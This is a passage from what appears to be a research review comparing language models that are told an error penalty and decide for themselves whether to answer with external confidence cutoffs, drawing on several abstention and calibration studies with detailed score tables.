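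The four models ran on default settings, so their scores don't reliably show which is best. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

### The effect of naming the abstention reply

Moon's November 2026 experiment separates whether the prompt makes abstention an obvious option from how high it sets the threshold. The earlier study varied the two together. The main experiment covers four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three stages of training. All twelve versions answered 1,000 short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

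With the original wording and a threshold of 0.75, all twelve models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, from −0.23 to −1.08 per question. Moon then added one line to the prompt for 500 of the questions: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained with and without this line, including three larger models that Moon tested in less depth.

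| Models | Added line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve | no | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the twelve | yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | no | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | no | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% |
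| OLMo 2 32B | yes | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention among the twelve models from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2) and by 5.5 points without it.

The flat result for the twelve might be a ceiling effect, because abstention has little room to rise from 93%. But four of the other models Moon tested, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions with the line in place, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

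Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold. At 0.75, average abstention among the twelve was 10% under one paraphrase of the rule and 35% under another that spelled out the credits. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when the model does not know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%. The added line both names the abstention reply and restricts the format of the answer. Moon cannot fully separate these two effects, but asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, so brevity alone does not explain the rise.

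Zong and colleagues found that models respond very differently to a plain "I don't know" instruction. On PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. Llama's answers were mostly correct, but there were too few of them for the system to be useful.

A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the threshold, and so is a good score. Under the original wording, OLMo 2 32B earned 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, clearly better than always abstaining. But it abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9, so it scored well at 0.75 because its usual abstention rate happened to suit that penalty.

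It is less clear whether frontier models share this insensitivity. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. None of Moon's four small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75 on 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA. Wang and colleagues found abstention nearly flat across stated penalties. Moon also cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models responded to an instructed threshold but departed from it. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

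### Decisions that no fixed credence allows

Average abstention rates can hide how a model's decisions on individual questions change with the threshold. A model with a fixed credence in an answer should answer at every threshold below that credence and abstain at every threshold above it. With a credence of 0.8, for example, it should answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9. As the threshold rises, its decision should therefore change at most once, from answering to abstaining.

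Suppose a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 but answers it at 0.9. Declining requires a credence of 0.5 or less, and answering requires a credence above 0.9, so no single credence is consistent with both decisions. An experimenter can detect this contradiction without knowing the model's credence or whether it is accurate.

Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, using the original wording. They occurred on 13.5% of the questions on average. The rate was 30% to 40% for the OLMo 3 versions, about 8% for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, and 1% to 3% for OLMo 2. At a threshold of 0.75, the OLMo 2 versions abstained on at most 5% of the questions, and a model that answers everything never reverses, so their low rate is not evidence of compliance.

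Some reversals could be random variation on questions where answering and abstaining have nearly equal expected scores. When Moon sampled five replies to the same prompt from the released OLMo 3 model, all five made the same decision on only 45% of the questions. But random variation does not explain why average abstention fell at the higher threshold, because a model that applied the rule noisily would reverse on some questions and still abstain more often overall as the threshold rose.

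Another explanation is that the instruction changes the model's credences. Reading a stricter threshold might lead the model to a different answer, or to a different credence in the same answer, and Moon's design cannot rule this out. The model would then still be acting on its credence each time.

The number of reversals also depends on how the grader recognises an abstention. Many replies contain no explicit abstention, and the grader classified them as non-answers because of their content. When Moon counted only abstentions stated in the first sentence, the reversal rate rose to between 32% and 54% for the OLMo 3 versions but was at most 2.3% for the other nine models. The evidence against a fixed credence is therefore strong for OLMo 3 and much weaker for the other models.

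With the added line about "I abstain", reversals nearly disappeared. The flat abstention rate is then compatible with fixed credences, if almost all of them are below 0.5. For the released OLMo 3 model, the credence would have to be below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions. Declining all 483 would be sensible if the model could not tell which ones it could answer, since only 32% of its forced answers to them were correct. But recalibrated P(True) provided better information. Across the twelve versions, it exceeded 0.5 on an average of 46% of the questions, and 71% of the forced answers to those questions were correct.

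### Paying the model to abstain

Zong and colleagues tested whether models respond differently to an error penalty and to a reward for abstaining, by setting one number at a time to an extreme value. They used GPT-5 mini and questions from PopQA. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been right. The implied thresholds below follow from the formula for a, b and c.

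| Points for correct, wrong and abstaining | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1, −1, 40 | none, always abstain | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty for errors from 1 to 100 should have made the model decline nearly everything, but its decisions hardly changed. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, though still too small. Abstaining then earned 40 times as much as a correct answer, so no level of confidence could justify answering, but the model still gave two thirds of the answers it could get right. Multiplying all the points by the same factor made almost no difference, as the rule requires.

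This seems to conflict with Moon's result. Moon's wording makes the threshold the credit for abstaining, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the two findings are compatible if whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The reward of 40 suggests that the amount can also matter, at least when it is extremely large. The decisions don't look like the output of an expected-value calculation in either experiment.

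The full I-CALM prompt asks for a stated confidence, announces the points and adds five principles about truthfulness and responsibility, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With all three elements, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. Without the points, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Removing the general advice about honesty therefore raised the share of questions answered by more than half as much as removing the points did.

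Removing the request for a confidence had the opposite effect. Coverage fell to 25%, and a smaller share of the released answers were wrong (26%), but the model also withheld many right answers. Stating a confidence apparently made the model more selective about which answers it withheld. The request makes the second of the four steps visible, but the model still has to make the comparison itself.

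Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with a filter that ranks answers by verbalized confidence and releases the same number of them. The share of wrong answers among those released was:

| Model | Coverage of both methods | I-CALM | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

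I-CALM's reported improvement over the filter averages 28.7% on a measure that rewards withholding wrong answers and releasing correct ones. Most of the improvement comes from Llama, where I-CALM scored 78% higher than the filter. With GPT-5 mini, it scored 8% lower. Because the filter is set to match I-CALM's coverage, the comparison tests only which questions each method answers. It does not test whether the model answered the right number of questions for a threshold of 0.7.

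### Giving the model the probability

If the models fail because they cannot estimate their chances of being right, giving them the estimate should fix their decisions. Moon tested this with a probe, a separate prompt that tests only whether the model can compare a probability with a threshold. The prompt contains a question, the model's own forced answer, a sentence such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%," and the scoring rule. The model then chooses between giving the answer and abstaining. Moon varied the stated probability from 20% to 95% and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

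At a stated probability of 70%, a compliant model gives the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstains when it is 0.9. At 95% it gives the answer at both thresholds, and at 20% it abstains at both. Moon's measure is based on how much the probability of giving the answer falls as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It takes the average fall in cases where the decision should change and subtracts the average fall in cases where the decision should stay the same. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

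The twelve versions averaged 0.037. A model that placed its thresholds correctly but switched gradually from abstaining to answering would also score below 1, but it would still reach 0.22 in Moon's example of a fairly shallow response. The released OLMo 3 model did shift in the right direction. The stated probability at which it was as likely to answer as to abstain rose from 55% to 68% when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Tulu 3 tended to answer even at the lowest stated probability.

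OLMo 3's decisions followed the probability stated in the prompt closely and the threshold hardly at all, which suggests that comparing the two is a step that fails. The result for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 is harder to interpret. Their decisions depended about as much on their own P(True) for the answer as on the stated probability, so Moon had not really replaced their estimates.

The same models sometimes did much better when the probe contained no question. The Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51 when told only that they had a candidate answer with a given probability of being right, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when they saw the question and their answer. They seem to lose whatever ability they have to compare two numbers when there is a question to answer, although the version without a question used only one prompt for each combination of numbers.

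Larger models generally responded more to the threshold. In the probe with real questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, based on 20 questions each. Yet when they had to decide about their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. These two models either form no usable estimate of their confidence when they answer, or form one and do not apply the rule to it. Either failure is a bigger obstacle for them than comparing a probability with the threshold.

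The models' stated confidence doesn't explain their decisions to answer or abstain either. Phi-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 or higher for 95% of its forced answers, so at a threshold of 0.75 it should have answered nearly every question. With the added line in the prompt, however, it abstained on 40% of them. Its P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85.

Wu and colleagues had already found a similar contrast in larger commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one test, a wrong answer lost a point, while a correct answer or a refusal scored zero. Answering could never score higher than refusing, so the models did not need to estimate their chances of being right. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, they refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

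Wu and colleagues then replaced the question with a pure gamble, in which one of four boxes holds a prize and the model may pick a box or decline. With the same points, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently apply the scoring rule correctly when the task required nothing else. Wu and colleagues say the models fail on real questions because it is difficult to combine several skills in one reply. But the poor odds are obvious in the gamble, whereas a model may be confident in its answer to a science question. A model that was certain of its answer would expect the same score from answering as from refusing, so overconfidence could explain part of the difference.

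### Splitting the decision into separate calls

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of separating the steps, which should help if combining them is the problem. With a stepwise prompt, they asked the model to answer, state its confidence and then decide whether to submit the answer, all in one reply. With prompt chaining, they split the steps into three separate calls. They first asked for an answer without mentioning points or refusal, then asked how likely that answer was to be correct, and finally gave the model the scoring rule and the earlier results and asked it to decide.

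The table shows average scores for six models on MedQA, GPQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In the first three columns of scores, the penalty is 8 and the threshold is 0.89. In the last column, a correct answer earns 8 points and a mistake loses 1, so the threshold is 0.11. Wu and colleagues divide the scores in that column by 8, so the maximum is again 1.

| Prompt | MedQA, t = 0.89 | MMLU, t = 0.89 | GPQA, t = 0.89 | GPQA, t = 0.11 |
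|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule or refusal option | −0.619 | −0.412 | −3.661 | 0.410 |
| Scoring rule stated | −0.573 | −0.361 | −3.471 | 0.400 |
| One stepwise prompt | −0.600 | −0.389 | −3.434 | 0.392 |
| Three separate calls | −0.162 | 0.012 | −1.312 | 0.364 |

At the high penalty, stating the rule improved the score little over leaving it out, and the stepwise prompt was no better overall. Separate calls avoided more than half of the loss on every set of questions, but hardly any of this improvement came from better answers. On GPQA, the score was 2.12 points higher with separate calls than with the stepwise prompt. Accuracy rose only from 46.2% to 47.5%, which accounts for about 0.12 of those points at this penalty.

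Separate calls may help because they lead models to calculate expected values. On GPQA, GPT-4o did this explicitly in 98% of its replies with separate calls and in 2% with the stepwise prompt. But GPT-4o mini also improved, from −4.33 to −0.97, while writing out the calculation in only 10% of its replies, so isolating the decision seems to help even without explicit arithmetic.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, showed the same pattern. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, OpenAI's o3-mini scored −1.74 with the rule stated and −0.52 with separate calls. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.41 and −0.23, respectively. Even with separate calls, both models did worse than if they had refused every question. Both are early reasoning models, from the beginning of 2025.

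The three-call method combines features of an external threshold and instructed self-abstention. As with an external threshold, a program first gets a forced answer and then a confidence for it, so the penalty cannot influence either. The model then makes the final decision, as in instructed self-abstention. If an operator replaced the third call with a line of code that compares the stated confidence with t, the result would be an ordinary external threshold on verbalized confidence. Comparing the single prompt with the separate calls therefore measures what is lost when the model does everything at once. Isolating the loss from the final decision would require comparing the separate calls with the version that uses code.

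Separate calls also have the weaknesses of verbalized confidence. On GPQA, GPT-4o scored −0.05 at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4, although a smaller penalty should make it easier to score well. This would happen if the model stated confidences between the two thresholds, 0.80 and 0.89, for many unreliable answers, which it would then give at the smaller penalty but withhold at the larger one. Recalibration could correct this in an external filter, but Wu and colleagues passed the raw confidence to the third call.

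At low penalties, the extra calls did harm. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a mistake lost 1, even a random guess among four options was worth making, but the models still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases. The operator then decides that the model will answer, so the model no longer needs to know the penalty.

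## Direct comparisons of the two methods

Three studies use the same questions to compare a model that is told the scoring rule with a program that applies a cutoff to a model's confidence. Wang and colleagues use the confidence that models state in their replies, while Terven and colleagues and Moon use P(True). Unless otherwise noted, scores in this section use Terven and colleagues' scale, where a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold t of 0.9, a system's average score can range from −0.9, if it answers every question wrongly, to 0.1, if it answers every question correctly.

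### A cutoff on stated confidence

Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, covers ten models from five developers at penalties from 0 to 100. The newest model is Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions; GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For HLE and GSM8K, the models answered 128 questions at each penalty.

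The model gives its confidence and its decision in the same reply, so both policies use the same answers. The prompt lists the points for each outcome and asks for a best answer and a numerical confidence, but it does not mention the threshold. Wang and colleagues then apply the cutoff λ/(1 + λ) to the stated confidence without recalibrating it. The penalty could have influenced the stated confidence too, but average confidence and accuracy hardly changed as the penalty rose.

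Two measures describe how far a model's decisions depart from its stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the one the threshold gives for its stated confidence. Normalized regret is zero on those questions and, on the others, equals the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. Suppose the penalty λ is 10, which makes the threshold 0.91, and a model answers with a stated confidence of 0.70. At that confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ = 11 gives a regret of 0.21, which is also 0.91 − 0.70.

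Neither measure depends on whether the answers are right. A model that gives full confidence to every answer and never abstains has perfect consistency and no regret, however many points it loses. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models (0.025) because its average stated confidence was 0.94, but it scored −0.790. GPT-5-nano had the highest regret (0.368), with an average confidence of 0.51, but scored higher, at −0.688.

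Consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and dropped sharply from 10 upwards. This drop could have happened without any change in the models' behaviour. Between those two penalties the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.91, and on HLE eight of the ten models stated average confidences between 0.76 and 0.94. If a model always answers and states a confidence of about 0.9, its decisions match the threshold rule until the threshold passes 0.9, and then almost never match it.

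The table gives the average scores at penalties of 10 or more, for the models' own decisions and for the cutoff.

| Model | HLE, own | HLE, cutoff | GPQA, own | GPQA, cutoff | GSM8K, own | GSM8K, cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | +0.007 | +0.019 | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 | +0.008 | +0.019 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | +0.007 | +0.003 | +0.022 |
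| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 | −0.289 | −0.019 | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.842 | −0.185 | −0.288 | −0.020 | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.795 | −0.115 | −0.178 | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.018 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | +0.002 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 | +0.011 | +0.020 |
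| Gemma 3n E4B | −0.862 | −0.295 | −0.590 | −0.152 | −0.106 | −0.099 |

On HLE, the cutoff improved every model's score by between 0.31 and 0.69, but every score remained below 0. A program that refused all questions whenever the penalty reached 10 would have scored higher than all ten models with the cutoff, without using any confidence score. The cutoff improved GPT-5-nano's score greatly by coming close to this kind of blanket refusal, since the model's confidence was so low that cutoffs of 0.91 and above left few of its answers. On GPQA, GPT-5-nano's own decisions to answer or refuse matched the cutoff's on only 0.5% of questions. Since the models answered almost everything, the cutoff must have withheld almost everything, and the resulting score of 0.000 is what a system would get by refusing every question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stated high confidence in many wrong answers,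 so the cutoff let them through.

The gap between the two methods is smaller at lower penalties. Averaged over all penalties, the cutoff still improved every model's score on HLE, by 0.11 to 0.29, but only Gemini 3 Flash scored above zero (+0.005). GPT-5-nano's score with the cutoff was worse on this average (−0.049) than at high penalties alone, because lower cutoffs let through more of its wrong answers. On GPQA, nine of the ten models averaged above zero over all penalties when they decided whether to answer, and the cutoff added between 0.02 and 0.16.

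Most models got nearly every GSM8K problem right, which left little room for improvement. With the cutoff, nine models improved by at most 0.006 over all penalties. GPT-5-nano fell by 0.009, from 0.434 to 0.425, and is the only model in the study for which the cutoff did worse. Its stated confidence on these problems averaged 0.81, while its calibration error implies that it was right about 97% of the time, so the cutoff withheld many correct answers. With 128 questions, releasing one more wrong answer at a high penalty lowers the score by 0.007 to 0.008, so the high-penalty differences on GSM8K amount to two or three errors at most.

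Wang and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding the instruction "Use your confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN," but abstention, regret and consistency barely changed. Although the models had the penalty and their own stated confidence, they still had to work out the threshold, which a program does with one division.

### Raw and recalibrated scores

Terven and colleagues state the confidence threshold in the prompt, so the model does not have to calculate it. They tell Qwen3-14B to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds a given number, such as 0.65, and otherwise to reply "IDK". The prompt then gives two worked examples, one of which is an abstention. The model still answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong, for an average score of −0.141 at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The filters described earlier scored higher,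 at −0.075 for raw P(True) and +0.024 for recalibrated P(True).

A smaller panel of 200 TriviaQA questions shows how the two methods respond as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Coverage, prompted model | Score | Coverage, recalibrated filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.0% | −0.033 | 46.5% | +0.081 |
| 0.65 | 78.5% | −0.075 | 41.0% | +0.049 |
| 0.75 | 78.0% | −0.150 | 23.5% | +0.019 |
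| 0.85 | 77.0% | −0.230 | 0.5% | +0.001 |
| 0.90 | 75.5% | −0.250 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 75.0% | −0.288 | 0% | 0 |

The prompted model's coverage fell by 3 percentage points over the whole range, and its share of wrong answers stayed between 43% and 45%. Its score dropped mainly because the penalty for the same mistakes rose. The filter's lead grew from 0.11 to 0.29, but that lead is useful only at the top of the table, where the filter still answered questions and gained points by doing so. From 0.85 upwards, it was ahead because it had practically stopped answering.

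One of Terven and colleagues' grading rules favours the filters. They count an empty or cut-off reply from the prompted model as an error, whereas a filter rejects such a reply and scores 0. They also apply the filters to forced answers, which come from a different prompt, so, unlike in RiskEval, the two methods do not always work with the same answers.

Moon found that, at a threshold of 0.75, unrecalibrated P(True) averaged −0.100 across the twelve small model versions, while the same models averaged +0.008 when the prompt stated the rule and included the "I abstain" line. The raw filter lost here after winning in Terven and colleagues' study mainly because the prompted models it was compared with answered at different rates. Terven and colleagues' model answered almost four questions in five, and Moon's answered about one in eleven.

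### Against a prompt that produces caution

In the main comparison, Moon tests this cautious prompt against recalibrated P(True) on 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The recalibration uses labels from the test questions, but Moon divides the questions into five parts and fits the curve for each part on the other four, so that an answer's own grade doesn't influence its score. The last column shows the score of a perfect selector, which would release every correct forced answer and no wrong one.

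| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, filter | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, filter | Score, prompt | Score, filter | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter had an advantage of 0.067 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.082) and did better in all twelve model versions. It answered more than six times as many questions as the prompted models. Its answers were less accurate than theirs, but well above the 50% accuracy needed for answering to score better than abstaining. At 0.75, the difference was 0.004 (interval −0.004 to 0.010). This does not settle which method is better at that threshold, because the filter gained only 0.012 over always abstaining, and the interval includes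 differences almost that large.

At 0.9 the filter was ahead by 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011), and both policies were within 0.01 of always abstaining. Grading about three replies per model differently would erase this lead. On the error-penalty scale, the lead is 0.016 points at 0.75 and 0.063 at 0.9, so it seems to grow fourfold, although the two leads are hardly distinguishable on the scale used here. The filter's share of the points available to a perfect selector fell from 39% at 0.5 to 10% at 0.75 and about 2% at 0.9.

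The results are very different when the comparison uses the original wording, which lacks the line about "I abstain". The table shows scores at a threshold of 0.75 for the four released small models and the four largest models that Moon tested.

| Model | Original wording | With the "I abstain" line | Recalibrated P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.058 | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −0.119 | +0.013 | +0.021 |
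| OLMo 2 7B | −0.200 | +0.006 | +0.005 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.219 | +0.001 | +0.031 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.125 | +0.026 | +0.060 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | −0.031 | +0.015 | +0.053 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +0.083 | +0.002 | +0.076 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.016 | +0.035 | +0.007 |

For SmolLM3, adding one line to the prompt closes most of the 0.25-point gap between the original wording and the filter. Any report that an external threshold beats a prompted model should therefore specify the prompt.

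The filter had the highest score for five of the eight models. For OLMo 2 7B, it was only 0.001 behind the prompt with the added line. It also came second for the two largest models, behind the original wording for OLMo 2 32B and the added line for OLMo 3.1 32B. The figures for these two are single estimates on 500 questions, and Moon ran both models with their weights rounded to 8 bits, which alone lowered the 7B OLMo 3's score by 0.024. For OLMo 2 32B, the original wording beat the filter by only 0.007. As described earlier, that model's abstention rate also did not rise with the threshold, so a different penalty could easily have reversed the order. Still, the filter does not always score highest, even with labels from the same questions.

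### Labels from other questions

Operators rarely have labels for the questions users will ask, so Moon fitted the recalibration on one dataset and applied it to the other.

| Labels from | Tested on | Threshold | Prompt | Filter | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.5 | +0.013 | −0.011 | −0.024 (−0.061 to 0.004) |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.75 | +0.005 | −0.066 | −0.071 (−0.091 to −0.033) |
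| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.5 | +0.038 | +0.142 | +0.104 (0.076 to 0.124) |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.75 | +0.012 | +0.015 | +0.003 (−0.007 to 0.015) |

When calibrated on TriviaQA labels, the filter was too lenient on PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, it released 29% of the answers, and its score implies that only about 52% of those were right. When calibrated on PopQA labels, it was too strict on TriviaQA. Being too strict does less harm under a penalty, because at this threshold withholding a correct answer forgoes 0.25, while releasing a wrong one loses 0.75. An operator who expects the questions to change therefore has some reason to calibrate on the harder set.

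The prompt in this comparison used no labels, but an operator who has labels can also use them to choose a prompt. Moon used the TriviaQA labels to choose among the original wording, the version with the added line and always abstaining. At 0.75 this selected the added line for eleven of the twelve models, and the choice beat the transferred filter on PopQA. At 0.5 it selected the original wording for ten of the twelve, which then averaged −0.062 on PopQA, worse than the filter's −0.011. This shows that a choice of prompt, like a calibration curve, can fail to carry over to new questions.

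In Terven and colleagues' study, the filter calibrated on TriviaQA also failed on NQ-Open, scoring −0.031. But it beat the prompted model, which scored −0.279 because it answered 57.1% of the questions and got 74.1% of those answers wrong. A badly calibrated filter may still be better than a model that answers too freely, but it loses to one that rarely answers.

### Equal coverage and newer models

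The comparison by Zong and colleagues removes this difference in caution, because both methods answer the same number of questions. As the previous section reported, the filter did better for GPT-5 mini and worse for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. At the implied threshold of 0.7, answering scores at least as well as abstaining only if at least 70% of the released answers are right. Neither method reached that level with any of the three models, so always abstaining would have scored higher in all six cases. For GPT-5 mini, the published rates give a score of −0.031 for the prompted model and −0.013 for the filter. The corresponding scores are −0.016 and −0.021 for Gemini, and −0.096 and −0.121 for Llama. A stricter cutoff could have avoided some of the filter's losses, but the design requires the filter to answer as many questions as the prompted model.

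Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the newest model in these comparisons. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare a stated error penalty with an external cutoff on frontier models from the second half of the year. Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty to four earlier frontier models, but their external safeguard had no adjustable cutoff.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 questions that ask which of five holdings (legal conclusions) a court attributed to a case it cited. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding, making "none of the listed holdings" the correct answer. Six language models chose an answer directly. Four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text, gave a probability for "none" that a program can compare with any cutoff.

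When none of the listed holdings was right, GPT-6 Luna still picked one 67% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 38% of the time. Demir then set cutoffs to compare the methods at equal rates of needless abstention, meaning abstention on questions that did list the right holding. At these matched rates, two of the decision models abstained on more of the questions with no right holding than five of the six language models did. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which abstained on 62.2% of them, against 57.7% for the best decision model.

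This shows that a strong recent model's own choice can beat an external probability, but it doesn't test the effect of telling a model the penalty for errors, since the prompts named no penalty and the probabilities came from a different model. A second check still helped. When a program accepted Gemini's answer only if the decision model pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while correct replies fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%. However, the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

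### When the external threshold wins, ties or loses

The table compares representative results. "Own" is the score when the model knows the rule and decides for itself, and "external" is the score with a cutoff. For Moon's models, "own" is the score with the prompt that includes the "I abstain" line.

| Study | Model | Questions | Signal | Recalibration | Threshold | Own | External | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
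| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | HLE | Verbalized | None | 0.91 to 0.99 | −0.688 | −0.004 | External wins |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | Verbalized | None | 0.91 to 0.99 | −0.517 | −0.169 | External wins |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | GSM8K | Verbalized | None | All tested | +0.434 | +0.425 | External slightly behind |
| Terven and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | P(True) | None | 0.65 and 0.85 | −0.141 | −0.075 | External wins |
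| Terven and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | P(True) | Logistic | 0.65 and 0.85 | −0.141 | +0.024 | External wins |
| Terven and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | NQ-Open | P(True) | Logistic, from TriviaQA | 0.65 and 0.85 | −0.279 | −0.031 | External wins |
| Moon | Twelve small versions | TriviaQA, PopQA | P(True) | Isotonic | 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.092 | External wins |
| Moon | Twelve small versions | TriviaQA, PopQA | P(True) | Isotonic | 0.75 | +0.008 | +0.012 | No clear difference |
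| Moon | Twelve small versions | TriviaQA, PopQA | P(True) | Isotonic | 0.9 | −0.005 | +0.001 | External slightly ahead |
| Moon | Twelve small versions | TriviaQA, PopQA | P(True) | None | 0.75 | +0.008 | −0.100 | External loses |
| Moon | Twelve small versions | PopQA | P(True) | Isotonic, from TriviaQA | 0.75 | +0.005 | −0.066 | External loses |
| Zong and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | PopQA | Verbalized | Cutoff set to equal coverage | 0.7 | −0.031 | −0.013 | External slightly ahead |
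| Zong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | PopQA | Verbalized | Cutoff set to equal coverage | 0.7 | −0.096 | −0.121 | External loses |

The external threshold outscores prompting by the widest margins when the questions are hard, the penalty is high and the prompted model keeps answering. Most of those advantages are of little use to an operator, because the threshold releases few answers or none, and refusing every question would score as well or better. Its advantage is more useful at moderate thresholds with a confidence score recalibrated on similar questions, where it releases a substantial number of answers and scores higher than refusing every question would.

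The two methods perform about equally when nearly every answer is right, as on GSM8K, or when the threshold is so high that a cautious prompt and a recalibrated filter both leave very few questions answered. The external threshold does worse when inflated confidence scores let through wrong answers that the prompted model is cautious enough to withhold. Scores can be inflated because nobody recalibrated them or because the labels came from easier questions. The threshold can also do worse when the model's own decisions about whether to answer pick out the right answers better than the available score does, as with Llama 3 8B in Zong and colleagues' test. Moon cites an experiment in which models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold at high penalties.

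## What a gap between the two methods is made of

An external filter can outscore a prompted model by answering a better number of questions, choosing better questions, or giving better answers to the questions it chooses. An experimenter can separate these effects by collecting a forced answer and a confidence score for every question, including those the prompted model declined.

### Three parts that add up to the gap

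The method calculates four scores on the same questions. Here are made-up results for 100 questions with a penalty of 3:

| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Filter at its own cutoff | 40 | 34 | 6 | 16 |
| B. Filter at the model's coverage | 80 | 56 | 24 | −16 |
| C. Model's choice of questions, forced answers | 80 | 54 | 26 | −24 |
| D. Model's choice of questions, its own replies | 80 | 52 | 28 | −32 |

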